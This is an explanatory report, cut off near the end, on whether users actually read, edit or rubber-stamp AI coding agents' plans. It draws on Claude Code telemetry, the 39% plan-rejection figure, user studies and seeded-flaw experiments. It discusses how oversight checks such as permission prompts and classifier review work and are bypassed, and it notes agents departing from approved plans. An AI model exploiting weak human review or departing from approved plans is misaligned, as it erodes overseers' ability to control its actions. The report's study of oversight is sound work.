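# Whether users read, correct or rubber-stamp AI agents' proposed plans

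## What counts as reviewing a plan, and what counts as rubber-stamping it?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Some agents start acting as soon as they receive a request. Others first write a plan, which lists the steps they propose to take, and wait for a person to approve it. This pause is meant to let the user see how the agent has interpreted the request and stop a mistake before it costs money or destroys work. The safeguard fails if the user approves the plan without reading it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often users read plans, and their measurements are easy to misread because a click on "approve" leaves much the same record whether or not anyone read the plan.

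### Plans and permission prompts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave people an agent to use as a daily assistant in a simulation, with no real bookings. One request was for a week in Japan in October, with a list of sights, a visit to the Nara deer park on a fixed day, and hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night. The agent wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail. Participants who controlled the planning stage could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split a step in two, before the agent carried out the plan.

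Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "plan mode". According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the agent reads files, explores the code and writes a plan, and in most configurations it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed with few interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. A keyboard shortcut opens the plan in a text editor, where the user can rewrite it.

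More specialized systems work similarly. In *Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents that help run particle accelerators, operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before the agent calls any tool. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows the scientist a card listing the samples it may use, the objective, the experimental budget and the method. Once the scientist clicks "Approve", the agent runs the whole series of experiments without further sign-off.

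Plan review is the point before execution when the user can accept, edit or reject the plan. It differs from a permission prompt, in which the agent asks the user to approve a single action during execution. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, for example, the agent shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no before it writes a file outside the user's project. A task has one plan, or a few drafts of one, but it can trigger dozens of prompts.

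Plan review and action approval also catch different mistakes, and the study by He and colleagues has an example of each. In a currency task, the user wanted two separate transactions, but the agent put both into one step of the plan. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it omitted one transaction. A user could fix this by splitting the step during plan review, but a user who saw only the actions, one at a time, could not add the missing step once execution had begun. In the Japan trip task, the plan was sound, but during execution the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only a check on that action could catch the error. Evidence about how people handle permission prompts is therefore weak evidence about how they handle plans.

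### What the user does and what the log keeps

A person shown a plan can do roughly five things: accept it unread, accept it after reading, edit it, reject it with a comment, or abandon the task. Rubber-stamping means approving a plan without the scrutiny that could have led to a different decision. The term describes how the person decided, so approving a plan unread is rubber-stamping even when the plan is good and no harm follows.

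A reviewer who studies every step, misses the flaw and approves the plan is not rubber-stamping. The approval is still overreliance, the usual term for accepting AI output that is wrong (rejecting output that is right is underreliance). Reviewers miss flaws for many reasons besides indifference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, badly presented cues, too little time, lapses of attention and gaps in training. And if the plan does not contain the information that would expose the flaw, reading it more closely would not have changed the decision.

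Most real cases probably fall between review and rubber-stamping. One participant in the study by He and colleagues wrote of having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". That person evidently looked at the plans, but whether the look amounted to scrutiny depends on the flaw. A glance is enough to notice that the agent is about to book the wrong country, but probably not enough to notice that one step contains two transactions. Light scrutiny is sometimes reasonable, since checking a plan to set an alarm clock can take longer than setting it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role they leave to the user, includes a level at which the user is mainly an "approver", and lists how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open question.

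Product logs rarely show whether a user reviewed a plan or rubber-stamped it. Claude Code can export telemetry, which is automatically recorded usage data. According to Anthropic's *monitoring usage* documentation, the record of each decision about a single action includes the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, such as a saved rule or the user's own choice, but no field shows whether the user read the request. An optional trace records how long a tool call waited for a permission decision. These records cover permission prompts, but a log of plan approvals in the same format would have the same gap. A one-second wait rules out a careful reading of a long plan, but a four-minute wait may mean either that the user read carefully or that they were away from the computer.

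Users may approve a plan by accident. In Claude Code's terminal interface, Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but at the plan dialog it approves the plan. Anthropic tells users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Esc first.

Rejections are ambiguous too. A user might choose "No, keep planning" because they have found an error, want more detail, or have just remembered another requirement. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* keeps a denied plan as a draft, so the plan's status alone would not show whether the scientist had refused it or nobody had answered it yet.

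### Why a rejection rate cannot show that anyone read the plan

Researchers handle this problem with signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well a judge separates a signal from noise. In plan review the signal is a flaw. Two quantities matter, and *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) gives the general formulas. Applied to plans they become:

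- Detection rate, H: the number of flawed plans that reviewers reject or correct, divided by the number of flawed plans they see.
- False-alarm rate, F: the number of sound plans that reviewers reject or change needlessly, divided by the number of sound plans they see.

Papers define a "hit" differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which language models rather than people act as the overseer, counts a correctly rejected error as a hit, which matches H here. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts the acceptance of correct AI advice as a hit and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. A high false-alarm rate in that paper therefore means people are too trusting, whereas in this report it means they are too suspicious.

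Let p be the share of plans that are flawed. For a reviewer whose only choices are to accept or reject, the overall rejection rate R is

R = pH + (1 − p)F

The first term counts flawed plans that the reviewer rejects, and the second counts sound plans that the reviewer rejects by mistake. In a hypothetical case with p = 0.3, 30 of every 100 plans are flawed. A careful reviewer with H = 0.90 and F = 0.17 has a rejection rate of 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.389, or about 39%. Someone who rejects 39% of plans at random without reading them has about the same rejection rate. This person is equally likely to reject flawed and sound plans, so H = F = 0.39.

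| Out of 100 plans | Flawed plans rejected (of 30) | Sound plans rejected (of 70) | Total rejected | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 27 | 12 | 39 | 3 |
| Random rejecter | 12 | 27 | 39 | 18 |

The totals match, but the random rejecter lets through six times as many bad plans. The two people differ in sensitivity, defined in signal detection theory as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. d′ is about 2.2 for the careful reviewer and zero for the random one. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes zero in general terms as the value at which a detector cannot tell signal from noise.

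The 39% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users reject that share of the plans Claude Code presents and takes this as a sign that they scrutinize plans more than permission prompts. That may well be true, but the rejection rate alone cannot establish it, even if we knew exactly what share of plans were flawed (p). With p = 0.3 and a rejection rate of R = 0.39, users could be catching all of the flawed plans, none of them, or any share in between. They would be catching all of them if they also rejected about 13% of sound plans, and none if they rejected about 56% of sound plans.

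A low rejection rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either. If only 2 plans in 100 are flawed, a diligent reviewer who rejects 90% of flawed plans (H = 0.90) and 1% of sound ones (F = 0.01) will reject fewer than 3% of all plans. Someone who saw only that rate could easily mistake the reviewer for a person who approves plans without reading them.

A detection rate can also mislead if it is reported without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every flaw. Even a correct rejection may be accidental, so *Beyond Accuracy* records a "right-reason hit" when the overseer rejects the faulty item and names the requirement it violated. Studies with human reviewers can do something similar by asking for written comments.

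### What each kind of evidence can show

Telemetry covers real users with real work at stake, in numbers no laboratory can match. It provides R but usually not H or F, because the developer does not usually know which of the logged plans were flawed. The users are also a selected group. In Claude Code, people generally turn on plan mode themselves, so they may be more inclined than others to read the plans. The company that publishes the data also chooses which figures to release, and Anthropic's 39% appears in an article that argues for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check.

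Grading a random sample of logged plans would solve much of this problem. Anthropic did something similar for actions, using a model to re-grade flagged sessions by how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The article contains no such grading of plans.

In a seeded-flaw experiment, researchers plant errors in some items and leave others sound, so they know p exactly and can calculate both H and F. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review AI plans for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted error (an incorrect step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps) and two contained none. All participants saw the same plans, and the researchers compared each person's written feedback with the list of planted errors, which is stricter than counting clicks. However, participants also saw the finished draft before giving their verdict,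 so they were judging the plan together with its result, which is not quite plan review as defined above.

The artificial setting could make participants review plans less or more carefully than real users do. Participants in such studies are paid by the hour and lose nothing if a bad plan goes through, which should make them careless. But Ghosh et al. offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, which encourages people to look for faults. He et al., who selected tasks with naturally imperfect plans instead of planting errors, paid £0.05 extra for each high-quality plan and each correct result. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

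The share of flawed plans in experiments is also much higher than anyone would want in a product. If three in five plans were flawed, the careful reviewer from the invented example would reject 61% of plans instead of 39%, with the same skill and effort. Rejection rates from experiments are therefore not directly comparable with those from products. Detection rates are more comparable, although people who constantly see flaws may stay more alert than people who rarely do.

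Some experiments measure only one of the two rates in the formula. Anthropic also tested permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers in a specially built environment, where one prompt in each session showed a planted, clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The test gives a detection rate for single commands, but Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers, and the test did not include plans.

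Direct observation can show whether someone reads a plan, which logs don't record. In a separate study, Ghosh and colleagues had 12 people think aloud on a video call while they worked, so the researchers could follow whether each person turned first to the plan or to the draft, and when they consulted the source material. But few people will approve a plan unread while a researcher listens to them explain their reasoning, so this method probably overstates how much people read in private. Twelve participants are also too few to establish how common any habit is.

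Interviews and surveys are the best source on motives, which can't be read from logs. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how far they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. Self-report is much less reliable on how well people review, partly because people prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, may not be aware of it. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the review aid that participants rated most helpful was not the one whose users accepted the fewest flawed plans.

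## How often do users accept or reject plans in real products?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In a limited search, we found no other developer that has published a rejection rate for plans, so most of what we know about plan review in everyday use depends on how we interpret the 39% figure.

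Rejections seem to have fallen from 7% of prompts to 3% since Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which put approvals at 93%. Claude may now propose fewer commands worth refusing, users may have become less careful, or the mix of users may have changed. Neither post breaks the figure down enough to show which.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command,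 and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, since a script can delete or upload files just as a shell command can.

The 3% therefore covers only the prompts that users have not switched off. People who bypass the checks let nearly every action through, but those actions aren't counted as approved prompts. Including them would make the share of the agent's actions that users stop even smaller.

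Someone who starts a session with bypassing of permission prompts enabled can still ask for a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first option in the approval dialog then begins "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS". A user who chooses it may not approve anything else before the agent finishes the job.

### What "rejecting" a plan involves

Anthropic gives the 39% rejection figure in a single sentence, without the number of plans or users behind it, the period it covers, or a definition of "reject". The company uses the figure to argue for auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. If people reject 39% of plans, their 97% approval of prompts looks more like a reflex and less like a sign that the prompts were fine. The figure may well be accurate, but anyone using it as evidence about plan review needs the missing details, even though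 Anthropic could argue for auto mode without them.

In the dialog that Anthropic's product documentation describes, the options for approving a plan differ mainly in how much the user will supervise afterwards. The only negative option is "No, keep planning", and there is no option to drop the plan altogether. This suggests that many of the 39% were requests for another draft, though the documentation is newer than the August figures and the dialog may have looked different when Anthropic collected them.

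Users can also leave the dialog by pressing Esc. Anthropic's log format for decisions about single actions has "user_reject" and "user_abort" as separate sources, so the company may be able to tell refusals from cancellations for plans too. Anthropic does not say whether the 39% includes both.

Users probably corrected some of the plans they approved, because they can edit a plan before approving it. If Anthropic counts an edited plan as accepted, the rejection rate leaves out corrections by some of the most careful reviewers.

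Repeated drafts matter even more. Suppose users work on 100 tasks and eventually approve a plan for each one, after sending back 64 drafts. Claude Code has then presented 164 plans, and users have rejected 39% of them. Those 64 rejections could be spread over 64 tasks with one each, or over 16 tasks with four each, in which case users approved the first draft for the other 84. Anthropic describes the figure as a share of plans presented, so it doesn't show how often users objected to the first plan for a task.

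### Why users might reject plans more often than prompts

Users may scrutinize plans more closely than permission prompts, as Anthropic suggests. Plans come up far less often, and approving one delegates more to the agent. When auto mode is available, the first option in the dialog both accepts the plan and starts auto mode, so the classifier makes most of the later decisions. Users do seem to give permission prompts little scrutiny, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command planted in their session.

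If users read plans closely, they should spend longer on long plans than short ones, and the plans they reject should be worse than the plans they approve. Anthropic could roughly check the first prediction from timestamps. To check the second, someone would have to grade a sample of approved and rejected plans without knowing what the user had decided.

Plans may also give users more to object to. Suppose that users object to 3% of individual items, whether the item is a command or a step in a plan, and that they reject a plan if they object to any of its steps. If objections to different steps are independent, the rejection rate for a plan with n steps is

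1 − 0.97ⁿ

For n = 16 this comes to about 39%, so users who applied the same standard to a command and to a step would produce both of Anthropic's figures. The independence assumption is crude, and Anthropic has not said how long its users' plans are. But plans for coding agents can be long. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85 plan files collected from public code repositories averaged 178 lines.

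Most single actions, by contrast, are harmless. Anthropic says that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. OpenAI researchers give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them, and an AI reviewer denied 7 of those. The reviewer looks for serious harm, so it would pass many commands that a user might refuse as unhelpful. Still, if real commands are similar, a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

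There is less evidence on how often plans are flawed. Google's coding agent Jules can carry out a plan without a person approving it, and in January 2026 Google added a second AI agent to criticize and refine those plans before any code runs. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) attributes a 9.5% reduction in task failures to this step. If the claim is right, at least some of the plans had faults that a reviewer could have fixed, but the claim doesn't include a share of flawed plans to compare with the 39%. Independently grading random samples of plans and commands would show how much of the gap comes from quality alone.

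The explanation that best fits the dialog is that users reject plans as a normal way of refining a request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and used language models to label each user message. Users pushed back on the agent's previous response about 46% of the time, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The labels are imperfect and these developers are early adopters. But if people redirect an agent in nearly half of all exchanges, we would expect them to reject roughly 39% of plans even if they gave plans no special scrutiny, and the 3% for prompts would be the unusual figure.

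Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in the same data, where a turn is one user prompt and everything the agent does in response. When an agent rarely asks questions, the plan may be the user's first chance to see the agent's assumptions, and some rejections will add requirements the user had left out. Anthropic could test this by reading what people type after they choose "No, keep planning" and comparing the next draft with the last one. This would help separate corrections of errors ("that file no longer exists") from afterthoughts ("add tests too").

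Finally, people who choose plan mode may be more careful than other users, or may save it for larger or riskier tasks, where they would check any proposal more closely. But users don't always make that choice themselves, because a team can make plan mode the default for a project and agents can apparently start planning on their own. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected contain 608 calls to a tool named EnterPlanMode and 2,966 calls to ExitPlanMode, the tool that presents a finished plan for approval.

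Anthropic could test for selection by comparing how the same person treats plans and prompts. General caution explains part of the gap if people who use plan mode also reject far more than 3% of their prompts, but not if they approve 97% like everyone else. Projects with plan mode on by default would offer another check, because even impatient users see plans there.

These explanations are compatible, and the published figures do not show how much each contributes. I can't rank them reliably without the text of the rejections, but given the design of the dialog, I doubt that refinement plays only a small part.

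Data on what happened after users approved a plan would be especially informative. If users often stopped the agent partway through or threw away the result because of a problem that was visible in the plan, their approvals would look careless, even with a rejection rate of 39%. Closer reading would not have helped with problems that appeared only during execution.

### Figures from other products

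A limited search found no comparable rate for Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules or OpenAI's Codex. The search did not cover research agents that let users edit their plans, so figures for those may exist. Published rejection rates would still not be directly comparable, because accepting and rejecting mean different things in different products.

In Google's Jules, users can expand each step of a plan, ask for changes in the chat or click to approve it. If they navigate away, Jules eventually approves the plan itself on a timer, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google presents this as a convenience, with "no need to babysit". An acceptance rate for Jules would therefore not show how often users approve plans unless Google separated the clicks from the timeouts.

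Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, separates choices that Claude Code combines. According to Moonshot's *Work Modes* documentation, users can reject a plan and stay in plan mode, reject it and leave plan mode, or enter comments for a revision. Moonshot could therefore report refusals and revisions separately. Approval counts would still need careful interpretation, because when the agent offers several approaches and recommends one, a user who picks another overrules the agent while approving a plan.

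Products also differ in whether users can edit a plan directly. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of planning in spreadsheet agents, notes that Cursor and VS Code keep the plan visible but that most tools do not let users change it in place. Without direct editing, users have to ask the agent for even a small correction, and the developer may count that request as a rejection, although the same correction made in an editable plan could be counted as an acceptance.

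Trębacz and colleagues discuss only single actions in Codex. They report that some users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, and that a "sizable minority" in OpenAI's internal traffic allow every command beginning with "python". Those habits closely resemble the ones at Anthropic. The post also reports that the AI reviewer approves about 99% of requests. That rate doesn't measure how often people approve them, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 97%.

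### What public datasets can add

Plans that developers save alongside their code are weak evidence of how often users accept plans. Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 repositories for files in the folders where Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini might store plans. They found 85 files in just 10 repositories, with 66 in a single repository. Developers revised only seven of the files across more than one commit (a saved set of changes). They may have edited the other 78 before first committing them, so the lack of later revisions does not show that they accepted those plans as written. The metadata also cannot show whether the agent carried out the plan.

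Logs of whole sessions are more promising, but the largest collection may contain few decisions about plans. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions on GitHub, nearly all with the Copilot cloud agent. Developers assign this agent a task, often through an issue or a comment, and it returns a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. The main human decision on record may therefore be about finished code. Another collection, TraceLab, covers agents on developers' own machines, but *AgentLogs* reports that TraceLab's creators remove the prompts and the agent's output before release, which would remove both the plan and the user's reply to it.

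*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers exported with SpecStory. Each session record contains the user's prompts, the agent's responses and its tool calls in order, so a researcher could see what the user did after any plan the agent proposed.

SWE-chat offers a partial outside check on Anthropic's figure. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call before the interruption was the one that presents a plan, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. They conclude that users often step in just as the agent is about to move from planning to execution.

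The published totals allow a very rough estimate of how often users interrupt at a plan. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in Claude Code sessions. If that rate held for all of the dataset's roughly 229,000 user prompts, users would have interrupted about 10,300 turns. About 1,500 of those turns would have ended at a plan, which is about half of the 2,966 plans presented. Counting only Claude Code, which accounts for 69% of sessions, lowers the estimate to about a third.

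Both estimates could be too high, because some interrupted turns contain no tool call. They could also be too low as rejection rates, if users can ask for another draft without ending the turn. They are far too imprecise to confirm the 39%, but they suggest that developers not covered by Anthropic's own statistics also reject a substantial share of plans.

The dataset probably underrepresents plans that developers rejected outright before giving up on the task, because a session may never enter the dataset if the developer abandons everything the agent produced. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire.io, which makes the logging tool. Within those limits, outside researchers could use the transcripts to count approvals, read the comments that follow rejections, and check how much of the code written under an approved plan the developer kept.

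## Do people read the plan, and how much time do they give it?

Of the 12 people in Ghosh and colleagues' study, four started with the plan, five went to the finished draft first, and three used the plan mainly for reference. Ghosh and colleagues describe engagement with the plan as universal because the interface showed everyone the plan before the draft. But they also mention participants who skipped the plan until a later exercise required them to look at some of its steps.

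A likely reason people passed over the plan is that the draft was already there. Someone who can read a finished summary of product reviews has little reason to start with a list of steps for writing one. Length can't explain it, because the plans in the two main tasks had only six steps each, while the drafts ran to 521 and 651 words.

When users review a plan before the agent starts work, they have no draft to turn to. Some of the people who went to the draft first might then read the plan because it is all they have. Others might still skip to the output by approving the plan and waiting for the result. The study can't show which would be more common. It had only 12 participants, so the share who read the plan first is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 14% to 61%).

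Five participants read the source material before asking the AI for help, and the other seven opened it only after the plan and draft had appeared. Someone who hasn't seen the source material can read every step of a plan and still be unable to tell that one doesn't fit. One participant skimmed the draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. An exercise about the AI's assumptions led this person back to one step of the plan, which seemed to rely on information missing from the source material.

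### Planning with an agent in Cocoa

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people spent planning with an agent. Cocoa is a document editor with a built-in agent, designed for researchers. The user highlights a question in their notes, the agent offers several plans, and the one the user picks appears in the document as a bulleted list. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, and assign each step to the agent or to themselves. They can then run the whole plan or go one step at a time.

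Fourteen PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers, all in or near computer science, tried Cocoa in late 2024. Each worked on two open questions from their own project notes, one in Cocoa and one with a chat window beside an ordinary document. Both versions used the same agent and the same tools for searching research papers, but the chat version had no interactive plan. One of the study's researchers then marked when each activity started and stopped in the recordings. The minutes below assume that each session lasted exactly 25 minutes, the paper's approximate figure.

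| Activity | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the agent (in chat, asking it for new work) | 21.5% (5.4 min) | 17.4% (4.4 min) |
| Carrying out steps and refining results | 15.2% (3.8 min) | 3.1% (0.8 min) |
| Inspecting results | 33.6% (8.4 min) | 54.1% (13.5 min) |

The one-minute difference in planning time could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The other two differences are statistically significant, so Cocoa changed what people did with the results more clearly than it changed how long they planned.

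Besides reading, the 5.4 minutes include choosing between plans, typing changes and returning to the plan after some steps had run. The time averages about one minute per step across the 86 steps that participants completed. A user who only had to read a plan and click "approve" would probably need less time.

Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. The paper's text correctly gives the share edited as 32.6%, but its table prints 36.5%. About two-thirds of the steps kept the agent's wording. Participants may have read and agreed with those steps, or not read them at all. They averaged fewer than two edits each, and the totals do not show whether most people changed something or a few people made most of the changes.

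Some edits adjusted or extended a plan after the agent had started, rather than correcting it beforehand. One participant reworked a paper search after seeing its results, so that it covered their preferred publication venues. After the agent had summarized some papers, another participant added a final step asking it what to pursue next. The published counts don't separate such edits from those made before the agent started.

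The reassignments are even weaker evidence of scrutiny. Most participants gave every step to the agent, including those Cocoa had assigned to the participants, and one explained that the session was too short to do their own steps. Seven of the 16 later used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more of the work for themselves, particularly strategic decisions and close reading. The lab sessions may therefore understate how much people take over when they have time.

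### Why Cocoa should draw more edits than an approve button

The same 16 people would probably have edited less if they had seen the plan in an approval dialog. In Cocoa, changing a step is as easy as fixing a line in one's own notes. In Claude Code, the user has to open the plan in a text editor or send it back with a comment. Cocoa also makes the user choose between several plans before anything runs. A hurried user can still pick the first one and press "Run all", but showing several plans encourages comparison more than showing a single plan with a button beneath it.

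The Cocoa participants also knew things the agent didn't. They had chosen the research questions, and they knew which authors mattered and which side topics would waste time. One deleted a step about autonomous vehicles because it was only loosely related to the project. In the simulation by He and colleagues, people judged plans for requests the experimenters had written, so they had less private knowledge to add. The Cocoa participants could also use the results afterwards, which gave them a reason to get the plan right.

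Research questions like these rarely have a single correct plan, so an expert can nearly always find something to adjust. Some of the 28 edits probably reflected an expert's preference rather than a mistake by the agent. The setting also encouraged editing, since a researcher introduced the system and stayed on the call.

Feng and colleagues did not test any of these explanations separately. Their chat version had no plan to approve, and they acknowledge that an agent that had to show an editable plan before acting would have been another strong comparison. A direct test would give some experts plans as editable lists and others the same plans with an approve button.

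### When practitioners say they read and when they skip

Experienced developers describe planning as a way to avoid work later. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. The developers questioned the agent's design choices, asking, for example, why the code needed two classes, and kept requesting more detail. One personally wrote the crucial code when the agent's plan kept missing the point. Another said it was better to settle the design first than to change the code afterwards.

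A vague request also gives users a reason to read the plan. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks for a plan and reviews it because the request is "relatively vague". An agent that misunderstood the request could do a lot of work and run up a bill before anyone noticed. By the same logic, a precise request for a small change gives the user less reason to read a plan.

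Developers check agents' work less closely when little depends on the result. One of the 17 was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, whereas another read every line of code that would go into a larger system. Both were talking about oversight in general, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about plans. The sample also leans towards careful users. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users at well-resourced organizations, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers.

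A plan can also affect how closely developers read the code. Many developers interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and took a good plan as a sign of good output. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. This makes a careless reading of the plan riskier, because a developer who misses a flaw in it may then rely on the same plan to judge the finished code. Developers may also fail to notice when the agent departs from a sound plan.

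Some developers get a second AI model to do part of the reading. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) has Claude write a plan and Codex criticize it, repeating until the two models agree. Another, quoted in *How developers split roles*, sends a specification to a second model and keeps the suggestions that seem useful, so this developer clearly reads at least the suggestions. The first developer might read only the final version of the plan, or none of it, and then a quick approval would be weak evidence of how much the plan had been checked.

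The available percentages are for permission prompts and other agent output, not plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (the answers overlap). The 48% is probably too high because it is self-reported. Risk made a large difference, with 77% saying they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests.

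The survey's answers about an agent's displayed reasoning may be more relevant to plans, since both are long texts about how the agent is approaching a task. About 42% of respondents sometimes stopped reading that text early or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. About 32% supervised agents less closely once the agents had proved reliable. In the interviews, one developer described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." If people treat plans the same way, they would be most likely to skip a long plan from a trusted agent shortly before a deadline. But an agent waits for the user to read its plan and doesn't wait for them to read its reasoning, so the 42% figure may not apply to plans.

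Newcomers also struggle with the amount of text. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial products, Operator and Manus. They found five main barriers, one of which was overwhelming communication from the agents. Manus typically outlines its steps and then produces a detailed log of its actions. A more thorough plan could therefore make users less likely to find the information they need, even when the plan contains it.

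### How long people look

Researchers have hardly measured how long people look at a plan before approving it. A limited search found no eye-tracking or scrolling data on agent plans and no product logs of review time. The closest figure, from Cocoa, combines time spent reading with time spent editing. The other measurements come from people looking at material other than agent plans.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) includes decision time among its outcomes. Its 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's action, each using one of four screens. Two of the screens differed only in how they organized the same facts, and the other two gave less information. Multiplying the time for one action by the number of steps would not give a sensible estimate for a whole plan, because someone reading a plan also has to check whether the steps are in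 the right order and whether any are missing.

People may not spend longer reviewing bigger tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) compared participants' estimates of how long each task would take them to do alone with the time they spent on the review. The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.17 (1 would mean that the tasks people expected to take longest always got the longest reviews). If people review plans the same way, they would spend about as long on a plan for a day's work as on one for ten minutes' work. However, the participants were not deciding whether to approve a plan, and a task that takes a person a long time may still be easy to check.

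Eye-tracking evidence suggests that the end of a long plan is at particular risk of being overlooked. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze and mouse movements as they read chatbot responses. On average, people gave the most attention to the early part. They quickly reached the end of short responses and went back over them, but with longer ones they spent more time near the beginning and progressed more slowly. The plan files that Abubakar and colleagues collected averaged 178 lines, which is long enough that the same could easily happen. Researchers could test this by putting the same error near the start of a plan for some readers and near the end for others.

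Viewing time, even if measured precisely, would not show whether people scrutinize plans. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how developers review code labelled as AI-written. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the developers looked at that code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Someone may look at a plan for a long time because they are checking it, because it is badly written, or because they are lost.

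Users' responses to a plan are better evidence that they took it in. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* labels each requirement a user raises by what prompted it, with a separate label for requirements raised after the user saw a plan. A user who responds to a plan by asking for something specific has probably read at least part of it. This method misses people who read the whole plan and have nothing to add, so it works best alongside a record of how long users spent on the plan.

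Viewing time is most useful for showing that a user did not read the whole plan. A 178-line plan with eight words on each line would take about six minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a user who approved it after 20 seconds cannot have read it all.

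## How often do people notice a flaw planted in a plan?

Without help, people may miss more than half of the flaws planted in an AI's plan. This is the most likely reading of the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the only one of its kind found in a limited search. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that one of the paper's analyses is reversed.

The 214 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. About 71% lived in the UK and the rest in the US. In July and August 2025, each spent about an hour on five writing tasks, always in the same order.

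| Task | What the AI had to write | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short notice about changes at a library | None |
| 2 | A report on user reviews of a productivity app | Wrong step: emphasize the positives |
| 3 | A persuasive essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| 4 | A summary of city council minutes for the mayor | Missing step: list the follow-up actions |
| 5 | A summary of new research on Anne Frank's death | Irrelevant steps: sort the article into themes, and stress her resilience and her diary |

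GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the plans. For the three flawed plans, the researchers told it what type of error to include and then checked the result. They wanted mistakes an AI could plausibly make by misreading a request, not obvious blunders. Their list of error types also included steps in the wrong order, but none of the five tasks included that type. The draft always followed the plan, so an error in the plan also appeared in the finished text.

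### One task as a participant saw it

In the second task, the participant played a researcher preparing an internal report for a product team. The screen showed the request and a file of 84 user reviews, 971 words in all. The report had to identify insights that could guide the product's strategy and support them with quotes.

Clicking "AI Assist Me" brought up a six-step plan and a draft. The first four steps were sensible: sort the reviews by theme, find the common complaints and praise, group them into broader categories, and choose quotes. Step 5 was the planted error, "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements." Step 6 was to combine everything into a single narrative.

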